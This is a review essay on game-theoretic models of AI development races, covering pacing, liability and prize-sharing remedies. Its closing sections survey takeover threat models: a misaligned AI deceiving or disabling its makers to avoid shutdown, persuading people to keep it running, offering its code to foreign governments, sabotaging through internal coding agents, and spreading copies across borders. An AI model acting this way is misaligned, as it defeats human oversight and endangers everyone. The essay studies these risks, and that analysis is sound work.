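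Both thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions. If σ is 0.2, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a racer is then less sure of winning. If second place is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, with σ back at 0.1, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

A large gap between the states can instead lead only the leader to pause. If the leader would win 90 per cent of the time when both made the same choice, this happens when C is between about 1 and 3.7. The leader still wins about two-thirds of these races.

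Roussel and colleagues use an unusual definition of a pause, in which a state takes full precautions and falls behind in speed but can still reach superintelligence. When both pause, one of them eventually gets the prize without any risk. If no realistic delay could make superintelligence safe, a mutual pause would only preserve the present situation, and the thresholds would depend on how much each state valued that.

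### When firms can watch each other and respond

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI firms to "pace the frontier" by developing more slowly while safety research caught up. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-maximising firms would do this without government intervention. In their model, each firm can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment, and in the basic version each sees what the other is doing.

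Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. As long as the more capable firm stays level with or behind safety research, there is no risk. Once it gets ahead, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits. The rate at which disasters arrive, called the hazard, may rise as the gap widens. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

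Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both firms always develop at top speed. In pacing, a leader that is not too far ahead of safety research slows or stops while the follower catches up, then both advance only as fast as safety research. They compare different patterns of risk using the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the results are as follows.

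| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing; lasting joint pacing is impossible |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is the extra profit growth the firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is smaller than this, racing is worth the risk for both firms. The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is the growth a firm gives up when it slows down alone. If the hazard is larger than this, slowing down is worthwhile even against a rival that keeps racing.

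At a hazard of 0.9, pacing together is worth 0.40 per unit of initial profit and racing together about 0.345, so both firms would prefer to pace. But Fudenberg and Koh give a case in which a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival never slows. The cautious firm gets about 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 from racing, so it needs some assurance that its rival will also slow down.

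The threat of a renewed race can provide that assurance. Suppose both firms pace, and each would race forever once either broke away. Neither firm then gains by breaking away, as long as pacing together is worth at least as much to each as racing together. Tan's players cannot make this threat, because the first deployment ends his game.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2 because racing offers little extra growth. Faster research also makes racing less dangerous, but Fudenberg and Koh show that this effect never outweighs the fall in the cutoffs.

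Their result concerns the chance of disaster more than its size. A disaster costs the firms only their profits, so the model varies its size only indirectly, through how much the firms care about the future. More patient firms have more to lose. Patience favours pacing if the hazard rises as the firms pull ahead of safety research, but it does not move the cutoffs if the hazard is constant. The model therefore only partly supports the idea that a worse disaster brings more restraint.

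Hidden capabilities make restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's new system stays secret for a fixed time before the firm deploys it. A firm can use that time to race unseen and gain a lasting lead before its rival notices and responds. Joint pacing is impossible at low hazards and possible at high hazards, however long the secrecy lasts. At hazards in between, if the maximum hazard is also low enough, joint pacing is possible only when the secrecy is short.

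In the example above with a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest delay that permits pacing is about 0.6 units of the model's time. The lead from racing in secret for that long would make a firm's profit about 36 per cent higher than if the two firms were level. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI firms could shorten the delay by reporting on systems before deployment.

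Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a related race in which a firm that stops cannot start again. When firms get only very unreliable information about each other, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. No such equilibrium exists when they can observe each other perfectly. When the firms have little confidence that their rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of confidence, they may either stop at once or race until the disaster comes.

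### Why the models disagree

Tan compares deploying now with coming second to a rival that deploys now and is equally likely to cause a disaster. Since holding back wouldn't reduce the danger, the danger doesn't affect the choice. In the other models, a competitor also considers what happens if its rival holds back, and mutual restraint lowers or eliminates the chance of disaster.

Tan's payoffs produce a coordination game once they include that possibility. Suppose AGI is worth 10, the loss is 100, and two players who both try to deploy are equally likely to deploy first. If neither deploys, each gets 0, the value Tan uses for doing nothing when he calculates the survival threshold.

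| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −20, −13 |
| A deploys | −13, −20 | −16.5, −16.5 |

Each player does best by doing what the other does, as in a stag hunt. If A is certain that B will deploy, A should deploy too, which is Tan's result. But A should wait if it thinks the chance that B will wait is above about 21 per cent. With a loss of 1,000, that threshold falls to about 2 per cent. A larger loss therefore favours restraint here, because a player needs less trust in the other to wait, but it has no effect on a player that is certain the other will deploy.

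Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas he describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes its rival will accelerate. He also expects restraint to break down near the end even if the sides can monitor each other perfectly, because a side that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. If both sides expect deployment to become worthwhile at some date, each has a reason to deploy just before that date, then just before its rival's new date, and so on. In a winner-takes-all race, this reasoning can undo a pause that both sides would prefer to keep.

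This argument leaves out the benefit of waiting. Tan assumes that longer research makes a system safer. The chance that it is safe is π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on research and λ is the rate of learning. If the research so far has brought that chance to 80 per cent, doubling the research time raises it to 96 per cent. With AGI still worth 10 and a loss of 100, a player that deploys now expects −13. It would do better to wait even if it then came second, because it would expect −4.

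Tan derives his thresholds from the payoffs at a single moment and leaves the question of when best to deploy to future research, so the thresholds do not include the gain from waiting. But a player gets that gain only if its rival also waits, and in Tan's game neither player can ensure that the other will.

### What a warning shot would change

A warning shot is a limited disaster that shows people how dangerous AI could be. Tan's examples are a market collapse set off by a trading agent, an AI system that cuts power to hospitals to balance the grid, and the use of AI to make a new pathogen. He predicts that such an event will not slow the race by itself. It may convince both players that D is larger than they thought, but D cancels out of their decisions whatever its size. In his model, a warning shot helps only if it leads governments to change the payoffs, for instance by sharing the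 prize or imposing private liability. A warning shot could even speed up the race if each player believes its own system is the safer one.

The prediction is too strong even within Tan's model. Developers may learn from an accident how much damage a failure does, and also that their systems are less reliable than they believed. If the estimated chance of a safe system falls from 80 to 40 per cent, the preemption threshold doubles, as in the earlier calculation. This effect isn't zero, though it is modest compared with the size of the suicide region.

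Under the other models, a warning shot could matter much more. In Roussel and colleagues' example with equal rivals, an event that raised the perceived loss from catastrophe from 1 to 3 would make a mutual pause stable, where previously racing was the only stable outcome. It would not end a race already under way unless both states changed course together, because a state whose rival is racing does better to race too until the perceived loss exceeds 8.9.

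This makes the prediction hard to test. The race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe, which Tan considers consistent with his model. But continued racing is also an equilibrium in most of the other models, and the two countries may simply have thought the risk small or the prize large. A serious accident would be a better test. If rivals then slowed down together without new liability rules or an agreement to share the prize, that would count against Tan's model. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was far smaller than the disasters he has in mind.

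### Facts that would decide which model applies

The most important fact is what a rival would do if one developer held back. If the rival would deploy an equally dangerous system at about the same time, Tan's comparison is the right one. If the rival would slow down too, or was racing mainly because it feared being overtaken, restraint lowers the chance of disaster and the size of the loss matters again. A country or firm can learn something about this from a rival's response to a small, visible and reversible slowdown. Tan accepts that a leader would weigh the full risk if it could verify that its rival was far from deployment.

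Rivals must also be able to see each other's progress soon enough to react. Fudenberg and Koh's results on hidden systems show why the gap between what firms have built and what they have released matters. When rivals cannot see inside each other's laboratories, a developer may act on Tan's assumption even if it is false.

Whether a single deployment settles the race also matters. If it does, the loser has no chance to retaliate or catch up. If systems improve in steps and rivals can match them, a developer that breaks an agreement can expect a response. DeepSeek's example suggests that at least some past leads were temporary, but it cannot show whether a lead in superintelligence would be.

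Another open question is whether a system that comes second can cause a disaster of its own. Suppose each of two systems has an independent 20 per cent chance of causing one. The chance of disaster is 36 per cent if both developers deploy and 20 per cent if one holds back. Holding back therefore lowers each developer's expected loss by 16 if a disaster would cause each a loss of 100, and by 160 if it would cause each a loss of 1,000. The loss no longer cancels out of the decision, even when the rival is certain to deploy. In a comment on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author notes that a mutual pause can then be the only equilibrium when the risk is high.

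Restraint is also more valuable if people use the time it gains to make systems safer. A pause in which nobody learns how to control AI only postpones the same choice, perhaps until the prize is larger. No one has measured λ in Tan's model or g in Fudenberg and Koh's for real AI safety research.

Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to competition between AI firms today, since those firms release systems repeatedly and can change pace in response to each other. Tan's model fits a final stage in which one system would be decisive and each side expects the other to deploy it within days or weeks. Competitors who expect that final stage to be winner-take-all have less reason to keep an agreement during the earlier stage. A slowdown is also easier to arrange before either side thinks the other is about to win.

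## Models in which losses are private or unequal

In Tan's race, waiting does not protect a developer from its rival's failure. Other models assume that losses are private, so a careless developer risks only its own gains and a careful rival keeps what it has earned. Private losses make developers more careful in these models, but often not careful enough. If they were enough, shared losses would be the main problem with an AI race.

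### Risking only one's own gains

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built a model that several later papers reuse. Developers compete for supremacy in some area of AI, which takes W rounds to reach by playing safe. In each round, a developer either plays safe, which costs it c, or plays unsafe, which costs nothing and makes it s times as fast. Developers split market revenue of b each round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize, B, and developers that finish together split it.

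A developer that always plays unsafe has probability p_r of losing everything it has gained, and one that plays unsafe half the time has half that probability. In any round, a developer's unsafe work may also be discovered, in which case the developer earns no revenue for that round.

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy the strategies that earn others more instead of calculating the best choice, so those strategies spread. Their 100 simulated developers meet in pairs. Some always play safe, some always play unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

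### Short races

A race is short if the prize, spread over the rounds needed to win it, far exceeds the revenue from each round. The table shows what a developer expects to win per round from the prize alone, given a prize of 10,000, 100 rounds, a speed of 1.5 and a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays safe | 50 | 0 |
| Developer plays unsafe | 60 | 30 |

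Each developer does better by playing unsafe, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Both play unsafe and expect 30 each, although they would get 50 each if both played safe. A 60 per cent chance of losing everything does not deter them, because a developer that plays safe against an unsafe rival is certain to lose the prize.

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when p_r is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33 per cent here. But safe play spreads only when p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent. Between these figures, developers would gain from a rule that forced them all to play safe. With five developers in each race instead of two, safe play spreads only above 94 per cent, because a larger group is more likely to include a developer reckless enough to win.

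Han and colleagues count payoffs per round, which is one of two assumptions that push these figures up. An unsafe developer therefore benefits from speed both by winning the prize and by winning it in fewer rounds. Counting per round is reasonable if the developer can go straight on to another race. If developers cared only about their total winnings, safe play would spread above 67 per cent.

The other assumption matters more for the division of losses. When an unsafe developer fails, its safe rival keeps the revenue it has already earned but does not get the prize, even though nothing stops it from finishing the work. If it did finish and collect the prize, the top right cell in the example would rise from 0 to 60, and playing safe would be the better reply to an unsafe rival. Safe play would then have the advantage above about 54 per cent, so a private loss restrains a race much more if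 the survivor can still win.

### Long races

In a long race, the prize is so distant that revenue from each round matters more. With a million rounds, a prize of 10,000 is worth only 0.01 per round. Han and colleagues set the revenue shared in each round (b) at 4 and the cost of safety (c) at 1, so two safe developers earn 1 each per round, while two unsafe developers earn 2 each but may lose everything.

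If nobody ever detects unsafe work, developers that start safe and then copy their rivals displace unsafe ones once p_r exceeds 25 per cent. But two unsafe developers earn more on average than two safe ones until p_r reaches 50 per cent. Han and colleagues therefore conclude that policy should encourage developers to take risks when p_r is between those values.

That advice depends on whose welfare counts. The model defines social welfare as the developers' average payoff and leaves out users' and bystanders' losses in a disaster, so it cannot show that society would gain from bolder developers.

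Detection has a large effect in long races and hardly any in short ones, because developers who are caught lose revenue but not the prize. With a 50 per cent chance of detection in each round, the strategy of always playing safe spreads among developers at any level of p_r.

Han and colleagues also test a version in which an unsafe developer's disaster destroys a fraction, γ, of its safe rival's gains as well as its own. In short races this makes little difference, since the safe rival has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left to lose. In long races it makes unsafe play more common, because playing safe no longer protects a developer's earnings. Without detection, the risk at which the copying strategy spreads rises from 25 per cent when the loss is private (γ = 0) to 50 per cent when it is fully shared (γ = 1). For developers that always play safe, the threshold rises from 64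 to 74 per cent. This is close to Tan's cancellation effect, although Han and colleagues' developers imitate each other and never compare going first with coming second.

### Unequal networks of competitors

Real firms do not all compete with each other equally. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues model the same race on networks, where each developer competes with its neighbours and copies the successful ones. The results barely change on a grid, where each developer has four neighbours, but they change a great deal on scale-free networks, where a few hubs have very many competitors and most developers have only a few.

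In short races, scale-free networks make unsafe play much rarer when all developers would gain from caution. In long races, they mostly increase risk-taking when it raises average earnings, but sometimes also when it lowers them.

Hubs have this influence because they take part in more races and so earn more in total, which makes others copy them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's earnings by its number of competitors, the effect almost disappears.

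Cimpeanu and colleagues then make some developers always play safe, starting with the best connected. In short races, a small number of these developers can shift the whole population towards safety. In long races, the best-connected developer alone is usually enough, even when everyone would have earned more by taking risks. They suggest that regulators could therefore concentrate on a few influential firms.

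Developers in this model differ in how many rivals they have, but each unsafe developer risks losing all of its own gains and no one else's. Simulations with up to about a thousand developers may also describe the wider AI industry better than the frontier, where a handful of firms watch each other directly.

### When only the winner can fail

Two papers from 2026 change who bears the private loss. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* uses a version of Han and colleagues' game in which only the winner can suffer a setback, or both developers if they tie. A developer that finishes behind keeps its revenue even if it worked carelessly, so a follower can neglect safety at no risk to itself until it catches up.

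From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The prize is 100. The winner's chance of losing everything is the share of its rounds that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The expected payoffs below are for a developer that makes the same choice in every round of a nine-round race.

| Choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
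|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against a safe rival | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against an unsafe rival | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At 60 and 90 per cent, safe play is the best reply to a safe rival. Against an unsafe rival, unsafe play is slightly better even at 90 per cent, because a safe developer is sure to miss the prize. A severe private loss therefore makes mutual restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

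The paper's evolutionary model gives similar results. In its reference case, the most successful developers always play unsafe when the maximum risk is 10 per cent. At 60 per cent they start unsafe and then copy their rival, and at 90 per cent they start safe and then copy their rival.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) extends these rules to as many as five companies, with AI language models as the players. With five companies, each one's share of revenue is so small that if all of them play safe, each loses 0.2 per round before anyone wins the prize. Companies in a crowded market can therefore be unable to afford precautions, even when a company that skips them endangers only itself.

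### Unequal exposure in Tan's race

In cases between a fully shared loss and a fully private one, both players suffer, but unequally. Tan assumes equal losses and leaves unequal ones to future research. His payoffs extend easily to unequal losses, though the result below does not appear in his paper.

The leader is the player who deploys first. Let D_L be the leader's loss in a disaster and D_F the follower's. As before, V is the value of AGI, S is the follower's share of it, I is the cost of deploying, and π is the chance that the system is safe.

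Deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D_L − I

Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D_F

Setting these equal gives the preemption threshold:

V = [I + (1 − π)(D_L − D_F)] / [(1 − 2S)π]

The formula depends only on the difference between the leader's loss and the follower's. Suppose I = 1, π = 0.8, S = 0 and the follower loses 100. If the leader also loses 100, the threshold is 1.25, as in Tan's model. If the leader loses 150, the threshold rises to 13.75. If the leader loses 95, or 5 per cent less than the follower, the threshold falls to 0, and a player would deploy even a worthless system to avoid coming second.

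Protection lowers a country's threshold only if the country is safer as the leader than it would be as the follower. The leader might be safer because it knows the deployment date and can prepare, or because it understands the system better. Suppose instead that one country has hardened its power grid and would lose 50 in a disaster whether it led or followed, while its rival would lose 100. The first country's loss cancels out when it compares leading with following, so its threshold is still 1.25.

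A difference in beliefs can have the same effect. Tan considers a player that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. This player sees an extra benefit in going first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If each player would lose 100 in a disaster, a player that gives its own system an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's a 79 per cent chance has a threshold of 0. A larger potential disaster makes such a player hurry, because it has more to gain from keeping the rival's system out of use.

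These results are so sensitive because the player assumes its rival will deploy. In the previous section's game with Tan's payoffs, both players can wait. When AGI is worth 10, waiting is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will wait exceeds a threshold. The table shows how that threshold changes with the leader's loss.

| Leader's loss (follower's is 100) | Preemption threshold | Chance of the rival waiting that justifies waiting |
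|---|---|---|
| 50 | Below 0 | 74% |
| 95 | 0 | 25% |
| 100 | 1.25 | 21% |
| 150 | 13.75 | Any |

If both players can wait, cutting the leader's loss from 100 to 95 makes restraint only slightly harder, while cutting it to 50 makes it much harder. Having slightly less to lose is therefore decisive only in the last stage of a race, when each side is sure the other will deploy.

A larger loss for the leader delays deployment but doesn't improve the leader's expected payoff when it deploys. With a loss of 150, the leader breaks even only when AGI is worth 38.75, but it deploys at an expected loss when AGI is worth between 13.75 and 38.75, the suicide region. When the winner takes everything, the width of that region is (1 − π)D_F/π, or 25 in this example, whatever the leader's own loss. The width is zero only when the follower has nothing to lose, which is the case of a purely private loss.

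### Making the deployer pay

Tan's first remedy is to create a private loss by law. A regulator would require the leader to hand over capital before deployment, either to an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond, a security that pays out when a specified event occurs. The leader would lose the money if it deployed an unsafe system. In the formula, a liability of 50 counts as an extra loss of 50 and raises the threshold from 1.25 to 13.75.

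Tan's target is the joint threshold for both players, at which a social planner would deploy. This threshold is 51.25 when each player's loss is 100. A liability of 2D, twice each player's loss, raises the preemption threshold to exactly that level. Tan concludes that this liability eliminates the suicide region.

Liability does not narrow the suicide region as he defines it. When the prize is worth 51.25, the leader expects to gain 41 from it, lose 20 in the disaster and 40 in liability, and pay 1 to deploy, for an expected payoff of −20. It deploys because coming second is also worth −20. With liability, the leader breaks even only when the prize is worth 76.25, so the suicide region runs from 51.25 to 76.25 and is as wide as before. Within that region, the leader still deploys at an expected loss to avoid coming second. Liability does prevent deployment until the two players' combined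 gain, excluding the liability payment, is at least zero.

Under a fine, the follower gets nothing. If the leader instead had to pay the money to the follower as compensation, each unit would make leading less attractive and following more attractive, so a liability of D would be enough to raise the threshold to 51.25. Both players would then expect a payoff of 0, and the suicide region would disappear. In this model, compensation works better than a fine and requires half the liability, provided that the follower survives to receive it.

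The size of the liability also depends on what triggers it. Tan writes that a leader should forfeit its capital for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. In his formula, however, the leader incurs the liability only if the system is unsafe. If forfeiture were certain, a liability of 40 would have the same effect as a liability of 200 under his formula.

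Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, but Tan argues that a penalty for uncertified deployment can deter even an existential disaster, because the same misalignment might cause a small accident or a fatal one and the developer cannot tell in advance which. The argument holds only if certifiers can recognise a misaligned system.

Tan accepts that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, and presents the rule as a guide for survivable disasters. He also accepts that a developer might consider forfeiture a reasonable price for total dominance. Another difficulty is that his players are sovereign states with no regulator above them. The rule is easier to imagine for firms within one country, where courts and insurers already divide other kinds of loss.

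### Sharing the prize

Tan's second remedy is a larger prize for second place. A share of about 49 per cent closes the suicide region, and both players then have an expected payoff of exactly 0. A liability does not close the region if nobody receives the payment.

However, the split has to be nearly equal, because most of the benefit comes from the last few percentage points. Even a share of 45 per cent gives a threshold of only 12.5. If the follower suspects that the winner will keep slightly more than it promised, much of the restraint disappears.

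The two remedies are stronger together. A liability of 50 alone gives a threshold of 13.75, and a 40 per cent share alone gives 6.25. Combined they give 68.75, which is above the planner's level, and the leader then expects a small gain. At these levels, a company would pledge no more than the cost of the disaster and give away less than half its winnings.

Tan's formula doesn't explain why competitors would agree to share. Bova and colleagues ask when firms would volunteer for a windfall clause, a pledge to donate part of their gains if they win. They assume the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm can gain by refusing while the others sign.

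In this model, whether firms gain by pledging to donate their winnings depends on how much they value donations compared with keeping the money. In the earlier example, two firms at full enmity know each other's capabilities and face a 67 per cent risk of disaster, so each has an expected payoff of one sixth of the prize. If both pledge the whole prize, neither gains by winning, so both take complete precautions. Each is then better off if it values the donated prize at more than 17 per cent of what it would get from keeping it. With five firms, the threshold is about 3 per cent. In a milder race, where enmity is half as strong and precautions slow firms relatively less, the threshold for two firms is about 60 per cent, so firms have the most reason to sign when the race is most dangerous.

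A firm might sign the clause while the outcome is open and regret it after taking the lead, but Bova and colleagues find that this is rarely a serious problem. A leader that could maintain only 20 per cent safety without the clause would accept a clause strong enough to guarantee complete safety if it valued donations at more than 17 per cent. It might ask for a smaller pledge, but it would rather keep the original than have no pledge at all. Only a leader far enough ahead to be fully safe without the clause has nothing to gain from it.

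This willingness is lower if the leader expects to lose less in a disaster. Bova and colleagues assume that a disaster destroys the whole value of winning. If the leader instead kept half of that value while its rivals lost everything, it would sign only if it valued donations at more than about 55 per cent.

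## Whether a misaligned AI would spare its maker

A leader that expected to keep part of its prize in a disaster would have less reason to be careful. Whether it could keep anything depends on what a misaligned AI would do to its maker, the company or state that built it. The common-fate argument is that the maker would fare no better than anyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state the extreme version in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Rendall and colleagues consider disaster uncertain but warn of a race that AI itself wins "and all humanity loses".

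The argument depends on three premises: the system's aims do not favour its maker, the maker is among those best placed to stop the system, and the system can do harm across borders. These premises are plausible for a superintelligent system that seeks power, but much less plausible for weaker systems.

### Aims that give the maker no special place

Rendall and colleagues worry most about harm that an AI causes as a by-product of whatever it is trying to do. They quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared humanity to ants in a valley that engineers are about to flood for a hydroelectric project. Ants that had helped the engineers would drown with the rest. Similarly, an AI that took land and energy for a purpose nobody intended would have no obvious reason to leave its developer's share alone.

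Some philosophers are more hopeful and suggest that a superintelligent system would adopt the values of an impartial and ideally rational person. Rendall and colleagues doubt that we can rely on this, because a system might recognise such values without acting on them. If it did act on them, it would be impartial and so would not favour its maker.

The premise is weaker for a system trained to take sides. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that states in a stand-off would want systems that strongly favour their own side and police their rivals. Such training could partly fail. For example, a military AI might keep protecting its own country's population after it stopped obeying the generals. People in the maker's country would then lose control of the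 AI but suffer less physical harm than people elsewhere. This is speculation about systems that nobody has built, as is the assumption that a misaligned AI would keep none of the loyalty its trainers tried to give it.

### The maker as an obstacle and as an ally

Rendall and colleagues point out that almost any aim gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off. They write about people in general and do not single out the maker as a first target, but the maker's staff run the data centres, hold the only complete copy of the system at first, and know its weaknesses. An AI that meant to take control would therefore have more reason to disable or deceive them than to act against a distant country. Rendall and colleagues also describe a stand-off in which people fear that the AI will gain the upper hand while the AI expects them to shut it down. Each side may then have a reason to strike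 first, even if both would rather cooperate, and the maker would be the most exposed on the human side.

The AI might instead keep the maker unharmed for a time, because it would need electricity, chips and repairs, which the maker already supplies. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent system could persuade people to leave it running. The maker would then be safe until the AI no longer needed its help, so the loss would only be postponed.

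Other countries could also be useful to the AI. Rendall and colleagues cite researcher Lukas Gloor's scenario in which the AI sends its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments that have little to lose, and promises to help them dominate the world. Such a government resembles Armstrong and colleagues' follower at full enmity. A government that accepted the offer might fare better than the AI's maker, at least until the AI no longer needed help.

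A developer may also suffer first because it uses its own system first. Coding agents are already crucial to AI engineering, according to Rendall and colleagues. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe OpenAI's plan to build an automated researcher to help align more powerful systems, though they note that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in 2024. They also cite Google DeepMind's interest in AI that would improve human oversight or even make it unnecessary. If a flawed system writes a developer's code and checks its next models, its mistakes or sabotage reach the developer before they reach any customer.

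If the developer notices the flaw, it may lose some months of work and its lead, but those losses fall on the developer alone. An unnoticed flaw may pass into every later model and reach everyone who uses them. Internal use is therefore a good reason to expect the developer to be harmed early, but it does not show who will lose most in the end.

### Harm that crosses borders

Copies of an AI could spread over the internet as computer viruses do. Rendall and colleagues add that a superintelligent AI might break into critical systems or steal secrets to use as leverage. National borders offer little protection against any of this.

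Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from the racers' own assumption that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. The likely makers are great powers, so a system able to overwhelm the great powers would, "by definition", threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

Some argue that the maker is more likely to lose control of an AI system if the system is powerful enough to give its owner a decisive advantage. Such a system would have to beat the other advanced AI systems of its day as well as existing armies. It would have to improve very rapidly, because slow improvement would give rivals time to catch up, steal the technology or attack the project. Rapid improvement would leave the maker little time to develop new methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail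 on a far stronger one.

This is the most convincing argument for common fate, because a government can't consistently claim both that superintelligence would defeat every army and that its own country would be safe from it. But the argument shows only that the maker is in danger, not that it would lose as much as its rival. And an AI might defeat a foreign army with the help of its own country's satellites, power stations and soldiers, but be unable to defeat that country without them. Katzke and Futerman would answer that superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, can act without people, and that this is part of its military value. That answer is strong if the system has already copied itself elsewhere, but weaker if all its hardware is in guarded buildings and the guards can cut the power.

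The argument has little force for AI well short of superintelligence. If systems improve gradually, as Katzke and Futerman accept they might, a misaligned one will face people and rival systems of similar ability. Its failures are more likely to be accidents that people can contain, and much of the loss will fall on whoever gave it access to something valuable. The company whose coding agent wiped a database lost its own data. A bank that let a faulty agent trade would lose its own money first, while the agent's maker might lose only a customer.

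Deployers have a strong reason to be careful about accidents of this kind, but the maker has a weaker one unless customers, courts or insurers pass the cost back to it. If thousands of businesses use the same model, one flaw can harm many of them at once, along with people who depend on them.

Firms and states may therefore face different risks. A firm can earn a great deal from AI that could never defeat an army, so it may reasonably expect large profits and limited losses. A state that wants military dominance needs a system so powerful that losing control of it would threaten the state as well.

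### How many people might survive a takeover

The makers of a misaligned AI could face the same risk of death as everyone else even if a takeover left some people alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die, on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

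The main danger in Greenblatt's account is industrial expansion. AI systems that filled the Earth with factories and power plants might boil the oceans or destroy the plants and animals that people need. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach. Even a slight concern for people might therefore be enough, and he puts the chance that such a concern exists and suffices at about 70 per cent. It might save only human lives, leaving the survivors in shelters on a ruined planet.

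He gives a 15 per cent chance of extinction from industrial expansion and a 4 per cent chance from systems that actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition. The fight for power could also kill many people, for instance through a pandemic, and he adds a 5 per cent chance that it would kill everyone. The total chance of extinction is roughly 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he estimates that about 35 per cent of people die, so the expected death toll is about half of all people.

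Critics in the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* dispute that slight concern for humans would be enough for an AI to spare them. One points out that a billionth of the reachable resources could be an entire galaxy. A system that valued other uses of a galaxy more than it valued the Earth would always choose those uses, just as a shopper who much prefers peaches to apples does not spend 1 per cent of the budget on apples. Greenblatt replies that he means an AI willing to make small sacrifices, as people often are. Few people, he says, would kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Another reader puts the chance that an AI would care even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. On Greenblatt's own reasoning, that figure would make extinction the likely result of a takeover. In an earlier online debate, *But why would the AI kill us?*, a participant put the chance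 that a takeover would involve billions of deaths nearer to 50 than to 99 per cent.

These estimates of how many people would die are not broken down by country. If half of every country's population died, the losses would still be equal, and Tan's cancellation effect would still apply. The losses would be unequal if the systems spared people useful to them, or if the fighting centred on the countries with the most data centres. Greenblatt mentions that killing fewer people could help the systems keep human allies during a transition, but he does not suggest who those allies would be.

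Survival also matters less to a government than to its citizens. In Greenblatt's scenario the survivors have no power, so a state that raced for dominance would lose the whole prize even if its population lived. The model by Bova and colleagues assumes that a disaster destroys the full value of winning, which fits such a government well but is much less apt for a citizen who mainly wants to stay alive.

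### Losing influence by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe without a takeover. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well today partly because they cannot function without human work. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of American output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI did most of the work, workers would lose their main source of income, and businesses would have less reason to produce what those workers want.

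The losses would probably reach some people before others. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain wealthy but lose influence over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. During the relative stage, people might still benefit from owning capital or from government payments, but those with neither would suffer earlier. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces this path from the spread of AI, through the loss of viable jobs, to people who cannot afford to survive. The owners of AI companies would be among the last to be harmed, and could grow much richer before then.

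Citizens would lose political influence for a similar reason. Kulveit and colleagues compare the process with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people. Such governments have less need to listen to citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits could also listen to them less, and if it replaced soldiers and police with AI, it would no longer need people who might refuse an order. Government payments could protect citizens from poverty, but would make them more dependent on a state over which they had less influence.

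Kulveit and colleagues expect the final loss to be global and permanent. A company that insisted on close human oversight would fall behind competitors that let AI decide, and its owners would face that pressure too. In time they might hold shares in a business whose decisions they could neither understand nor change. Kulveit and colleagues do not say how quickly each group of people would reach this point, but they do say that the economy, culture and the state may drift away from human interests at different rates.

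A shared fate that arrives this slowly is a weak reason for restraint, because an executive or minister could enjoy the gains for an entire career and leave the losses to successors. There may also be no single maker to hold responsible. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society could slip out of human control even if each AI system did exactly what its user asked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore class this as a risk from aligned AI.

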